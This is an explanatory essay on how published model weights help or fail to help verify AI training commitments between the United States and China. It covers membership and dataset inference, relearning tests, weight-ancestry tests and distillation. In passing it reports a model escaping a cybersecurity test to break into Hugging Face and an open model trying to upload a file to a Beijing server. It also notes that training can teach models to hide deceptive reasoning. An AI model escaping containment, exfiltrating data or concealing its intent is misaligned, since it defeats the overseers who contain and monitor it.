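# Verifying AI development commitments when one side publishes weights and the other does not

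## What is being promised, and what would it mean to verify it?

Verifying AI development commitments means checking whether companies and governments keep their promises about how they build AI. These promises can cover the data that goes into a model, the computing power its developer spends on it, and the tests it must pass before release. The United States and China, which build most of the world's leading models, held official talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on the subject. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, while the leading American laboratories keep their best ones on their own servers. An American official who doubts a Chinese company's account of its model can therefore often download the model and examine it, whereas a Chinese official checking an American company's account can at most send the model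 questions through the company's own service.

### Weights, and what usually stays behind

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, which determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them to improve the output. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, test it in private and alter it.

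Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across trillions of words, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the right fragment slightly more probable. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a piece of software. A grader (a person, another model or an automatic test) scores the attempts, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. This stage strongly shapes the model's behaviour, including which requests it refuses, how long it reasons before answering and how it handles tasks with many steps. A developer can also train its model on the outputs of another developer's model, which is known as distillation.

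All this work produces a set of weights, but its history is in the training data, the training code, and the records: logs of what went in and when, the grader's scores, intermediate copies of the weights, and the hours each machine ran. Developers commonly publish the weights and none of the rest. People often call such models "open source", but Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, describes the label as imprecise because the developers do not usually release the training data or code. "Open-weight" is more accurate. An open-weight developer publishes its weights, whatever else it withholds, while a closed developer lets others use its models only through its own service.

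A published weights file does not change, so testers in Beijing and Washington can confirm that they hold identical copies and compare results. A closed developer can change the model behind its service at any time, and an outside user may not notice. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and that users can often strip out its safeguards with little effort. A developer's promises about what it will do before release therefore matter more when it publishes the weights.

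### Five kinds of promise

A training commitment is a promise about how models are made. These promises fall into five kinds. The examples below are illustrations, not the terms of any existing agreement.

| Kind of commitment | Example | What the promise is about |
|---|---|---|
| Data left out | No laboratory protocols for making viruses more dangerous in the training text | The process, though it may leave traces in the model |
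| Methods avoided | No training of the model's visible reasoning to look harmless | The process |
| Limits on compute | No training run above 10^26 operations | The process |
| Limits on capability or pace | No model above an agreed score on a hacking test before an agreed date | Finished models, including unreleased ones |
| Tests before release | Outside testers probe the model for help with biological weapons before anyone can download it | The process, though others can repeat the tests on the model |

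The right-hand column matters because the two kinds of promise need different evidence. If a developer promises that its model cannot do something, a sceptic with a copy can try to make it do that thing. Checking a promise that the developer never did something requires evidence about the past, which the model may or may not contain.

The clearest case of a promise about the past is a promise that a developer did not use a particular training method. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can read this text for signs that the model is planning to cheat or deceive. If the developer also penalises the model in training whenever the reasoning looks bad, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving as before, and the reasoning would no longer be a reliable warning sign. A promise not to train in this way is therefore worth having,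 but reading the model's reasoning is not enough to verify it, because harmless-looking reasoning could come from a well-behaved model or from the training that the developer promised to avoid.

Limits on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model (counted in FLOP, for floating-point operations), are also promises about a process. A common rule of thumb puts the compute of pretraining at

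C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each fragment of text and D is the number of fragments in training. With 50 billion weights in use and 30 trillion fragments, this gives about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Had the developer trained on twice as much text, the compute would have doubled and the file would be exactly the same size. An outsider with the weights can read off N but has to take D from the developer or estimate it some other way. Nor does the formula count reinforcement learning, failed runs or experiments, so a limit has to specify whether they fall under it.

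Promises about data fall between the two sorts. A developer might promise that a model cannot explain how to make the virus more dangerous, which is a claim about the finished model, or that its training data never included the protocols, which is a claim about its training. Either can be true without the other. A model might work out a protocol from ordinary biology textbooks, or it might have been trained on the protocol and lost the ability to repeat it through later training. Promises about pre-release testing divide in a similar way. Anyone with the weights can check the published results by running the same tests, but that does not show that the developer had the results before release, or that a bad result would have prevented the release.

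That leaves capability, which is mostly the easy case but has two complications. First, a model's abilities depend partly on the software around it. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, attributes much of the danger to this "harness", which can turn a chatbot into an agent that runs code and acts without supervision. A tester with a poor harness may find a model below an agreed ceiling when a better harness would put the model above it. Second, promises to slow down, like those in proposals for pacing AI development, cover every model a developer has, and often nobody outside the developer has seen its most capable one.

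### Declarations, correctness and completeness

Verification means gathering evidence about another party's conduct to judge whether it is keeping its promise. It commonly starts from a declaration, which is a party's formal statement of what it has or has done, because checking a specific statement is far easier than searching for any wrongdoing. For example, a developer might declare that it trained three large models this year and give the data sources, compute and test results for each.

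A verifier then has two things to check, which nuclear inspectors call correctness and completeness. The declaration is correct if those three models had the history the developer gives for them. It is complete if it omits nothing that belonged in it, such as a fourth model. A declaration can be entirely correct and still incomplete, since a developer could describe three models truthfully and run the forbidden experiment on an undeclared fourth.

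Published weights mainly help outsiders check whether a developer's declaration about that one model is correct. They help very little in checking whether the declaration is complete, since a developer that publishes some models can keep others back. Either side could have hidden models, so both need verification, though the closed side also withholds the weights of its publicly known models.

No verification method gives certainty, and arms control has generally not required it. The usual standard is whether the other side would detect a significant violation in time to respond. How strict that standard is depends on the promise, because a single undeclared model with dangerous abilities could matter far more than a slight overrun of a compute limit.

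Who does the checking also matters. A company's own staff, an outside auditor, or an embedded evaluator with continuing, employee-like access can verify the company's practices for its board. These arrangements may work well and still not reassure a foreign government, which has no particular reason to believe an auditor that its rival's company chose and paid. Verification between states requires evidence that the suspicious state can assess for itself or that comes from someone both states trust.

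### Who is open and who is closed

In late 2026, the division between open and closed weights runs roughly along national lines. Hedlin lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable open-weight models. Hall reports that OpenAI and Anthropic keep the details and code of their most powerful models secret. According to a Mozilla report Hall cites, seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight.

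There are exceptions on both sides. Meta, an American company, published the weights of its Llama models, while China's Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but kept others closed, such as Qwen2.5-Max. Some open-weight developers belong to neither country, such as Mistral in Paris. Openness is a business decision that a company makes model by model, so an agreement that relied on it would depend on something a company can stop doing.

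Open models trail the best closed ones, but not by much. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. That estimate covers one domain at one date, and the gap may differ for other abilities. Such comparisons can also leave out models that closed developers have built but not released, and those models can matter. For example, the OpenAI model that escaped from a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and broke into the platform Hugging Face was, in Hall's account, experimental.

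Hedlin argues that this imbalance is an obstacle to agreement. If both countries had frontier open-weight models, their commitments would be comparable, and each could more easily accept a common standard. If America proposes rules for open-weight models while it has none good enough for the rules to cover, the proposal risks looking like a pretext for holding back China's industry. This seems right, and America could have the same suspicion if China proposed strict rules for secret models. But if both countries published weights, they would have comparable evidence only about the finished models they released. They would still know little about each other's training methods or unreleased models.

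### What governments and companies have agreed

Part of the current dialogue between China and the United States has run through trade diplomacy. China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, during a round of consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). President Xi Jinping was then on a state visit to Washington, which produced a list of eight points. The seventh sets up a China-U.S. AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026).

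The American version is nearly identical, but it calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it, and promises the next exchange "by" November where the Chinese text has "in" November. Both wordings are from ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither passage mentions declarations, inspection or limits on training. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some analysts in the report thought the working-level contacts worthwhile.

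On 29 September, four days after the visit ended, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during both training and deployment. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

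The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". Of the five kinds of commitment, it comes closest to tests before release, although it promises a system of oversight. The four layers include no ceiling on compute or capability and no list of forbidden data or methods. The external auditor is the most useful part for verification, but reports to the company's board. No Chinese company signed, and China gets no access to the findings.

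Expectations for November were somewhat higher. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

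Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced an understanding that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether the AI Dialogue held its own session that month. The military understanding is a promise about how armed forces use AI, so it falls outside all five kinds of training commitment. By late November neither government had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). There was little trust between the two sides. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models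 being used for cyberattacks.

None of these arrangements, on the terms made public, provides for verification between states. Under the incident channel, each government would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, which is something like a declaration. But the sender decides what counts as serious, and the recipient has no right to check whether the warning is accurate or whether there were other incidents. An exchange of testing practices could be more useful later. If the two countries agreed on how to measure a dangerous capability, either could run the test on any model whose weights the other's developers had published. Testing a closed model would still require its developer's cooperation.

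## What do published weights reveal about the data and methods used in training?

Published weights are mainly evidence about the finished model, but training leaves traces in them. A model tends to predict text from its training data slightly better than similar text it has not seen. It also tends to relearn a suppressed skill faster than it learns a new one. A model that started from another model's weights still resembles them after a great deal of further training. Of these traces, only the resemblance between weights is strong enough evidence to settle most disputes today.

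### Was a given text in the training data?

Membership inference means judging from a model whether a particular document was in its training data. The usual method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next fragment of a text. The tester runs the document through the model and averages the probabilities it gave to the fragments that actually came next. Training raises the probabilities of the text it covers, so a very high average suggests that the model trained on the document. The document may also just be easy to predict, as a standard software licence is. To allow for this, the tester computes the same average with a second model that did not train on the document, and flags the document only if the first model's average is higher by some margin.

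Much recent work tries to make the score more accurate. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses only the places where the model's top guess was wrong, because training on the document will still have raised the right fragment's probability there. Where the guess was right, both models probably gave the right fragment a high probability, so comparing them reveals little. This method needs only the probabilities, which some closed services supply. Weights allow finer measurements. A method in *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026) uses gradients, the adjustments that training would make to each weight in response to the document. Computing them requires the weights.

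These tests work fairly well on fine-tuning data, the smaller dataset used to adapt a trained model to some purpose. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that they have had limited success on pretraining data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that larger models train on larger datasets and go over them fewer times, so each document affects the model less.

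Tests for whether a particular document was in the training data have high error rates. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried the standard tests on models of 160 million to 12 billion weights whose training data was public, so they knew the right answers. In most settings the tests barely beat guessing. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a method that needs much more computation, because the tester trains many comparison models, some with the document and some without. In practical settings its AUC was still below 0.7. AUC is the chance that a random document from the training data outscores a random one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. An outsider could hardly repeat the method on a commercial model, because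 it requires much of the training data.

An AUC of 0.7 corresponds roughly to a test that catches 20% of the documents in the training data while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. If an auditor runs such a test on 10,000 laboratory protocols, of which the developer used 100, it will flag about 20 of the 100 and about 495 of the remaining 9,900. About 96% of the flagged protocols will therefore be false positives.

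Dataset inference gets round much of this by testing a whole collection at once. The tester scores the suspect collection and a second collection from the same source that the model cannot have seen, then compares the averages. If seen documents score d standard deviations higher on average than unseen ones, and each collection has n documents, the gap between the averages has a statistical strength of about

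z ≈ d × √(n/2)

An almost useless test, with an AUC of 0.53, has a d of about 0.11. With 100 documents in each collection, z is about 0.75, which is not statistically significant. With 1,000, it is about 2.4, a gap that would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) combined several membership scores in this way and distinguished the parts of a public dataset used in training from the parts held back. It had no false positives, although its significance threshold was lenient (p below 0.1).

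The test works only if the second collection differs from the first solely in being unseen. Duan and colleagues found that some impressive earlier results came from comparing older documents with newer ones, so the tests had detected the documents' dates rather than whether the model had trained on them. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general objection. To know how often a test gives false alarms, one would have to run it on a copy of the model trained in the same way but without the document, and nobody outside the developer can make that copy.

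Whoever controls a text can test for its use in training by writing many equally plausible versions of some detail, publishing one at random and keeping the rest secret. If a later model assigns a clearly higher probability to the published version than to the others, either the published version influenced its training or the result is a coincidence, and the tester can calculate how likely such a coincidence is. Institutions that hold sensitive laboratory protocols could mark them in this way. The method would help only with future training and with material that somebody controls, but a foreign government could check a positive result for itself.

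A negative result is much weaker evidence. Training on the document may have changed the weights too little for the test to detect. The developer may have trained on a translation or summary, which conveys the content without the wording. Or the auditor may have tested the wrong documents, having had to guess which ones the developer used.

Two checks on Kimi K2, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, show that a simple version of the test can establish little. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, reports both. The model filled in the missing word in 180 of 256 passages from literature, but it did not reproduce the continuation of any of 30 New York Times articles. The literature result does not identify a source, because people quote famous books all over the internet. The newspaper result is equally consistent with Moonshot leaving the articles out of the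 training data and with it including each of them once.

An auditor who finds nothing can at least show that the test was capable of finding something. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), an audit of a different property of language models, accepts a clean result only if the same test, on the same copy of the model, also detects a fault that the auditor planted. Without this rule, it would have reported three false clean results on models that had not loaded properly. For training data, the equivalent of the planted fault is a document that the developer certainly used, ideally an obscure one that appears once. Developers seldom publish lists of such documents. Moonshot, for example, released its data collection method for Kimi K3, its large model of July 2026, but not the datasets, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. An open-weight developer could easily publish a short list of ordinary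 documents confirmed to be in its training data. This would make negative results on its models considerably more informative.

### Did the developer leave out a kind of material?

Promises about data usually concern a topic, such as virology or hacking, which no list of documents can cover. The best current example is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot announced it in late October 2026 and released its weights in November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 with much more post-training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do.

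Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot found the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this later training grew, although nobody had aimed for that. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content scattered through its general data and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both from the public version's training and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then ran an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, allowing three attempts per task to turn a flaw into a working attack. A version trained with the security material included solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

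Moonshot deserves credit for publishing this rare comparison with and without the data, but the gap may be very small in absolute terms. Constantin also gives Moonshot's figures for K3 (33.3%) and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash (85.7%). All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18), so the test very probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks without the data. Two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about half the time. The rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro, ten tasks on the same assumption, is far too large to be chance, and it happened even though the data had been removed.

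The score would be weak evidence about the data even on a much larger test. A developer could lower it without removing any data, for instance by training the model to do badly on exploits at the end. A high score also does not show that Moonshot broke its word, because a model may work out attacks from ordinary programming knowledge. Maier describes the removal as covering only the later stages of training, so whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining would have carried over.

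Outsiders can now test several of these points, most directly the model's level of ability. Britain's AI Security Institute ran the model on three new simulated networks and found it comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Moonshot had justified the release partly by saying that the model was still less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months. The tests differ, so the two findings need not conflict, but the institute's result casts some doubt on Moonshot's justification.

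Testers can also compare K3.1 Pro with its predecessor, K3, because Moonshot published K3's weights and a technical report, as described in The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, provides an independent baseline for K3. K3 scored 32% on its benchmark, which measures whether a model can build a complete attack from a known flaw. That is close to the 33.3% on Moonshot's own test, but the tasks are different, so the similarity is only mild reassurance that Moonshot's test is of ordinary difficulty. Running the NIST benchmark on K3.1 Pro would be more useful.

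Having both sets of weights might also help with the claim about reinforcement learning. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a way to judge whether a model was trained on a particular task. The auditor runs the task on the released model and its starting model, and looks for the kind of change that training on that task tends to produce. The method needs the exact starting model or something close to it, and a way to tell whether an answer is right. Both requirements could plausibly be met here, since the auditor would have both sets of weights and a hacking attempt either works or does not. An auditor could try the method on public collections of security exercises. It is most likely to detect exercises on which the model improved noticeably, and would miss those that taught the model little.

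Outsiders cannot repeat Moonshot's own comparison because they would need the version that scored 90.5%, and publishing that version would defeat the purpose of the removal.

### How fast does the model relearn?

Relearning tests are meant to show whether a model never learned a subject or later training suppressed what it had learned. In both cases the model fails questions about the subject. The tester trains it further on that subject and measures how quickly it improves. Suppression usually leaves most of the knowledge in the weights, so a little training brings it back, whereas a model that never learned the subject has to learn it from the beginning.

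The main experiment comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For others, a filter searched each document for terms typical of research on dangerous pathogens. The strictest version removed every document with at least two such terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. This two-stage filter added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

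The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about hazardous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the filtered models for some 10,000 steps on about 300 million fragments of the kind of text the filter had removed, and the models mostly did not regain the missing knowledge. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred steps.

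A second result may be more useful to a verifier. When the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, those with an added safeguard quickly recovered their knowledge of hazardous biology, while the filtered models did not. General encyclopedia articles contain very little about dangerous pathogens, so if a model's score on the subject jumps after this training, the knowledge was almost certainly in the weights already. A developer that had promised to leave the subject out of the training data would then have to explain the jump, though it could still argue that the model had pieced the knowledge together from permitted text.

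Slow relearning is harder to interpret. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about a billion weights on a corpus from which they had removed medical documents. For some models, they also interrupted training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The largest models needed 0.10 million fragments after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with this suppression, about 20 times as many.

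This helps safety but complicates verification. The model that shows the least medical knowledge is one that repeatedly processed medical documents during training. If its developer had promised never to use those documents, the developer would have broken that promise, yet the relearning test would make it appear to have kept the promise especially well. A treaty might reasonably allow the practice, since it serves the same purpose as a ban on the documents, but it would have to include an explicit exception.

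A more basic problem with using learning speed as a measure is that different sets of weights can give identical outputs but learn at different speeds. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the weights of the Deep Ignorance models without changing their outputs. After 293 updates on the forbidden subject, the rewritten filtered model reached 69.3% accuracy on the training questions, against 68.9% for the original unfiltered model. Another rewrite made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

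These short runs do not show that filtering achieved nothing over the 10,000 steps of the original experiment. They do show that a single measurement of relearning speed partly reflects which of several equivalent forms of the weights the developer published. A dishonest developer could choose a form that relearns slowly. A careful tester would try several equivalent forms and report the fastest, but fast relearning would not prove hidden knowledge, since the rewritten filtered model also learned fast. Recovery after unrelated training seems the most robust of the relearning tests, though it can count against a developer but cannot clear one.

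Relearning tests would add little for Kimi K3.1 Pro because the model can already do most of what a tester would try to teach it. They could help with narrower subjects on which the model fails, but O'Brien and colleagues had an unfiltered version of their model for comparison, and outsiders have no such version of K3.1 Pro.

The model's size is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each fragment. By the rule of thumb for training compute, training on 300 million fragments would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a tiny fraction of what the original training took. But holding and adjusting all 2.8 trillion weights at once takes a large cluster of specialised chips, which a government institute could arrange but most academic groups could not.

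### Was the model built from another?

Tests of shared ancestry are much more reliable. Further training changes a model's weights but does not scramble them, so a tester can use published weights to check a developer's account of where its model came from. Such accounts are often missing. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA* that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, document no parent model.

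*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest method for testing whether one model was trained from another's weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own set of weights. Their order is arbitrary, because swapping unit 5 with unit 90, along with their connections, leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. So if two developers start from separate random weights, unit 5 in one model should resemble unit 5 in the other no more than it resembles any other unit. If one model started from the other's weights, the two units will resemble each other more closely, because further training only partly changes each unit's weights.

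To test whether two models are related, the tester takes the same layer from both, measures how similar every unit in one is to every unit in the other, and finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. If the models are related, units mostly pair with the unit in the same position, and if they are not, the pairing looks random. A standard formula gives the probability that unrelated models would line up so well by chance, and the tester combines the results across layers. The calculation holds whatever data either developer used, so training on the same text does not make unrelated models look related.

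Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture. The test found all 69 related pairs. For each, the probability of so strong a result between unrelated models was below 10^-307, too small for the computer to represent. The test worked even for a model trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its parent. It also confirmed that a leaked model from the French company Mistral descended from Meta's Llama 2. Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. The outputs of one Llama 2 descendant differed more from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models did.

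A developer that wanted to hide a model's parent could shuffle the units after training, which would defeat the simple test without changing the outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version, which pairs the units twice, using two internal signals that any such shuffle should affect in the same way, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Its result is not an exact probability, but it behaved like one on the 141 unrelated model pairs, and the test still found every related pair. It also worked when the researchers replaced individual layers and trained the replacements to imitate the originals. A determined state might still find a disguise that defeats it, since nobody can list every possible disguise in advance.

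Later methods cover more cases. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) traces models back to their random starting weights and tests the method on descendants of Llama 2 trained on between 5 million and 500 billion additional tokens. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to distinguish models that share a base from those that only belong to the same series. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads a few hundred megabytes instead of the whole model and gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear. It can also estimate the proportions of the models combined in a merged model.

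Under an agreement, such tests could confirm that K3.1 Pro descends from K3, or show that an open model its developer declared as new was built on an undeclared one. Ancestry also matters for compute limits, because a model's total training compute includes that of its ancestors.

However, the tests need both sets of weights, so only the side that keeps its weights secret can run them. If an American laboratory suspected that a Chinese company had stolen its weights and published a modified version, it could compare the two privately, but to convince anyone else it would have to show its own weights to someone. If the laboratory had instead built its secret model on Chinese open weights, the Chinese company could not run the test.

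### Distillation is much harder to prove

A developer distils a model by training a second model, the student, on its answers, without copying its weights. The student can start from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues class it as independent of the original model. Their test would correctly find no shared ancestry, but that result would not rebut an accusation of distillation.

According to Quartz, Anthropic wrote to the US Senate in the summer of 2026 that Alibaba had carried out "the largest known distillation attack" against it. Quartz's report gives no response from Alibaba. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July, said that distillation lets Chinese companies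 build much better models than their chip supply would ordinarily allow, and could bring them within a few months of the American frontier.

K3's weak results on hacking tests seem to be thin evidence for the accusation against Moonshot, though The Decoder suggests they support it. A model trained on a cautious model's outputs might well be good at general tasks and poor at attacks, but so might a model whose developer had not trained it much on security. K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's own hacking test is well over twice K3's, and Moonshot attributes the improvement to its own further training.

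Similarity between two models' answers is better evidence, but it has limits. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models that share no weights by running each on 250 inputs and measuring how similar the results are, using models known to be related as a reference. It presents this as a way to find suspicious pairs for closer study. There is usually a possible innocent explanation for the similarity, because the internet is full of text written by chatbots, and any developer that collects web pages will train on some of it. Two companies may also buy similar data or reward similar behaviour. A tester would have to show that the student resembles the accused teacher more than it resembles other models of the same period, and more than those other models resemble the teacher.

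The accuser's usage logs can show that a group of accounts sent millions of carefully chosen questions and collected the answers, but not whether those answers were used to train a model, to test a rival product or not at all. Only the accuser holds the logs, so it can choose which parts to release, and customers' privacy gives it a reason, sometimes a good one, to release very little. Anyone can examine the accused company's weights, but they contain no record of who asked the accuser's model which questions.

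The accuser could combine its logs with a dataset inference test. It is unusually well placed to run one because it can produce the matching unseen collection that such tests normally lack. It would have the same version of its model that produced the logged answers answer the same questions again. The new answers would come from the same source as the old ones, but no customer would have received them. If the accused company's model assigned systematically higher probability to the old answers than to the new ones across many thousands of questions, innocent contamination from the web would be an unlikely explanation.

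Anyone with the two lists of answers could repeat the calculation on the public weights, but they would have to trust that the accuser had labelled the lists honestly. The accuser could support its labels by depositing a sealed copy of its logs with a third party before the accused model was released. The test might also fail if the accused company had reworded the answers before training. No public accusation so far seems to rest on such a test. It would work only against an open-weight developer, or a closed one whose service supplied probabilities for chosen text, so it would be much less likely to catch a company that distilled a rival's model and kept the result secret.

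### Which promises can these tests check?

Most of the tests can catch a developer in a false statement more easily than they can confirm a true one.

| Promise | What could refute it | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| These documents were not in the training data | A clear preference for randomly marked versions, or a strong dataset inference result | Very little, unless the same test detects documents the developer confirms it used |
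| The training data left out this subject | Knowledge of it that returns after unrelated training | Continued ignorance after heavy retraining, though suppression can have the same effect |
| The model descends only from the declared one | Weights that match an undeclared model | A match with the declared parent, and none with other available models |
| The developer did not distil a particular rival | A preference for answers the rival actually sent out | Very little |
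| The developer avoided a particular training method | No established test | No established test |

The last row includes the promise not to penalise a model for its visible reasoning. The reinforcement learning audit might show that a developer used certain exercises, but not how it graded them. A verifier needs the training records to check promises like this, whether or not the developer publishes its weights.

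For the other rows, publication puts the open-weight developer at a disadvantage. Releasing its weights does little to prove that it complied, but lets rivals, copyright holders and foreign governments look for violations for as long as copies exist. A closed developer that made the same promises would face only the crudest of these tests. An agreement that relied heavily on these tests would therefore give open-weight developers a reason to stop publishing.

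## What do published weights leave hidden?

Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open-weight models are an unusually practical place for the United States and China to start cooperating on AI. Researchers anywhere can download such a model and check it against an agreed standard, so the two countries need "no blind trust or specialized infrastructure". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already tested DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour, and a think tank affiliated with the Chinese government has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

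A month later Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic, called openness "irrelevant" to his main fear, which is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build stronger models than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He suggested that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security.

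Both arguments can be right because they concern different halves of verification. Loke and Casper's argument is about correctness, or whether statements about a released model are true, while Amodei's is about completeness, or whether there are other, undisclosed models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a similar division for large-scale computing and split each half in two. A verifier has to establish that declared models were made as their developer says, that they have the required properties, that known data centres did nothing undeclared, and that there are no hidden data centres. Published weights help a verifier check a model's properties and, to some extent, its origins, but they hardly help with the data centres.

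Loke and Casper do not claim otherwise. They propose a technical working group that would begin with standards for high-risk open-weight models and might later set limits on closed ones. Amodei would deal with the secret military model mainly by restricting China's supply of chips. He also wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but testers can only test models they know about. His worry applies equally to a secret American model.

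### Models that stay inside

Alibaba shows how quickly an open-weight developer can change course. From January 2025 it withheld the weights of its largest models, the Max line. On 12 August 2026 it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max model it had opened, according to its Qwen team's code repository. On 16 November it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026).

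Alibaba said it had removed training data meant to improve Qwen4-Max's hacking ability and kept data for defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws. Moonshot said much the same about Kimi K3.1 Pro, but outsiders can download that model and retrain it, or compare it with its predecessor. With Qwen4-Max, they can only send questions to Alibaba's service. They cannot check whether Alibaba built it from Qwen3.8-Max, which has the same number of weights (2.4 trillion) and could have passed on its hacking ability.

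Alibaba's reasons for closing the model may be purely commercial. But Stan also notes that in October Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Publishing weights makes it easier for outsiders to find such behavior, and a company may well notice that its closed rivals face less of this scrutiny.

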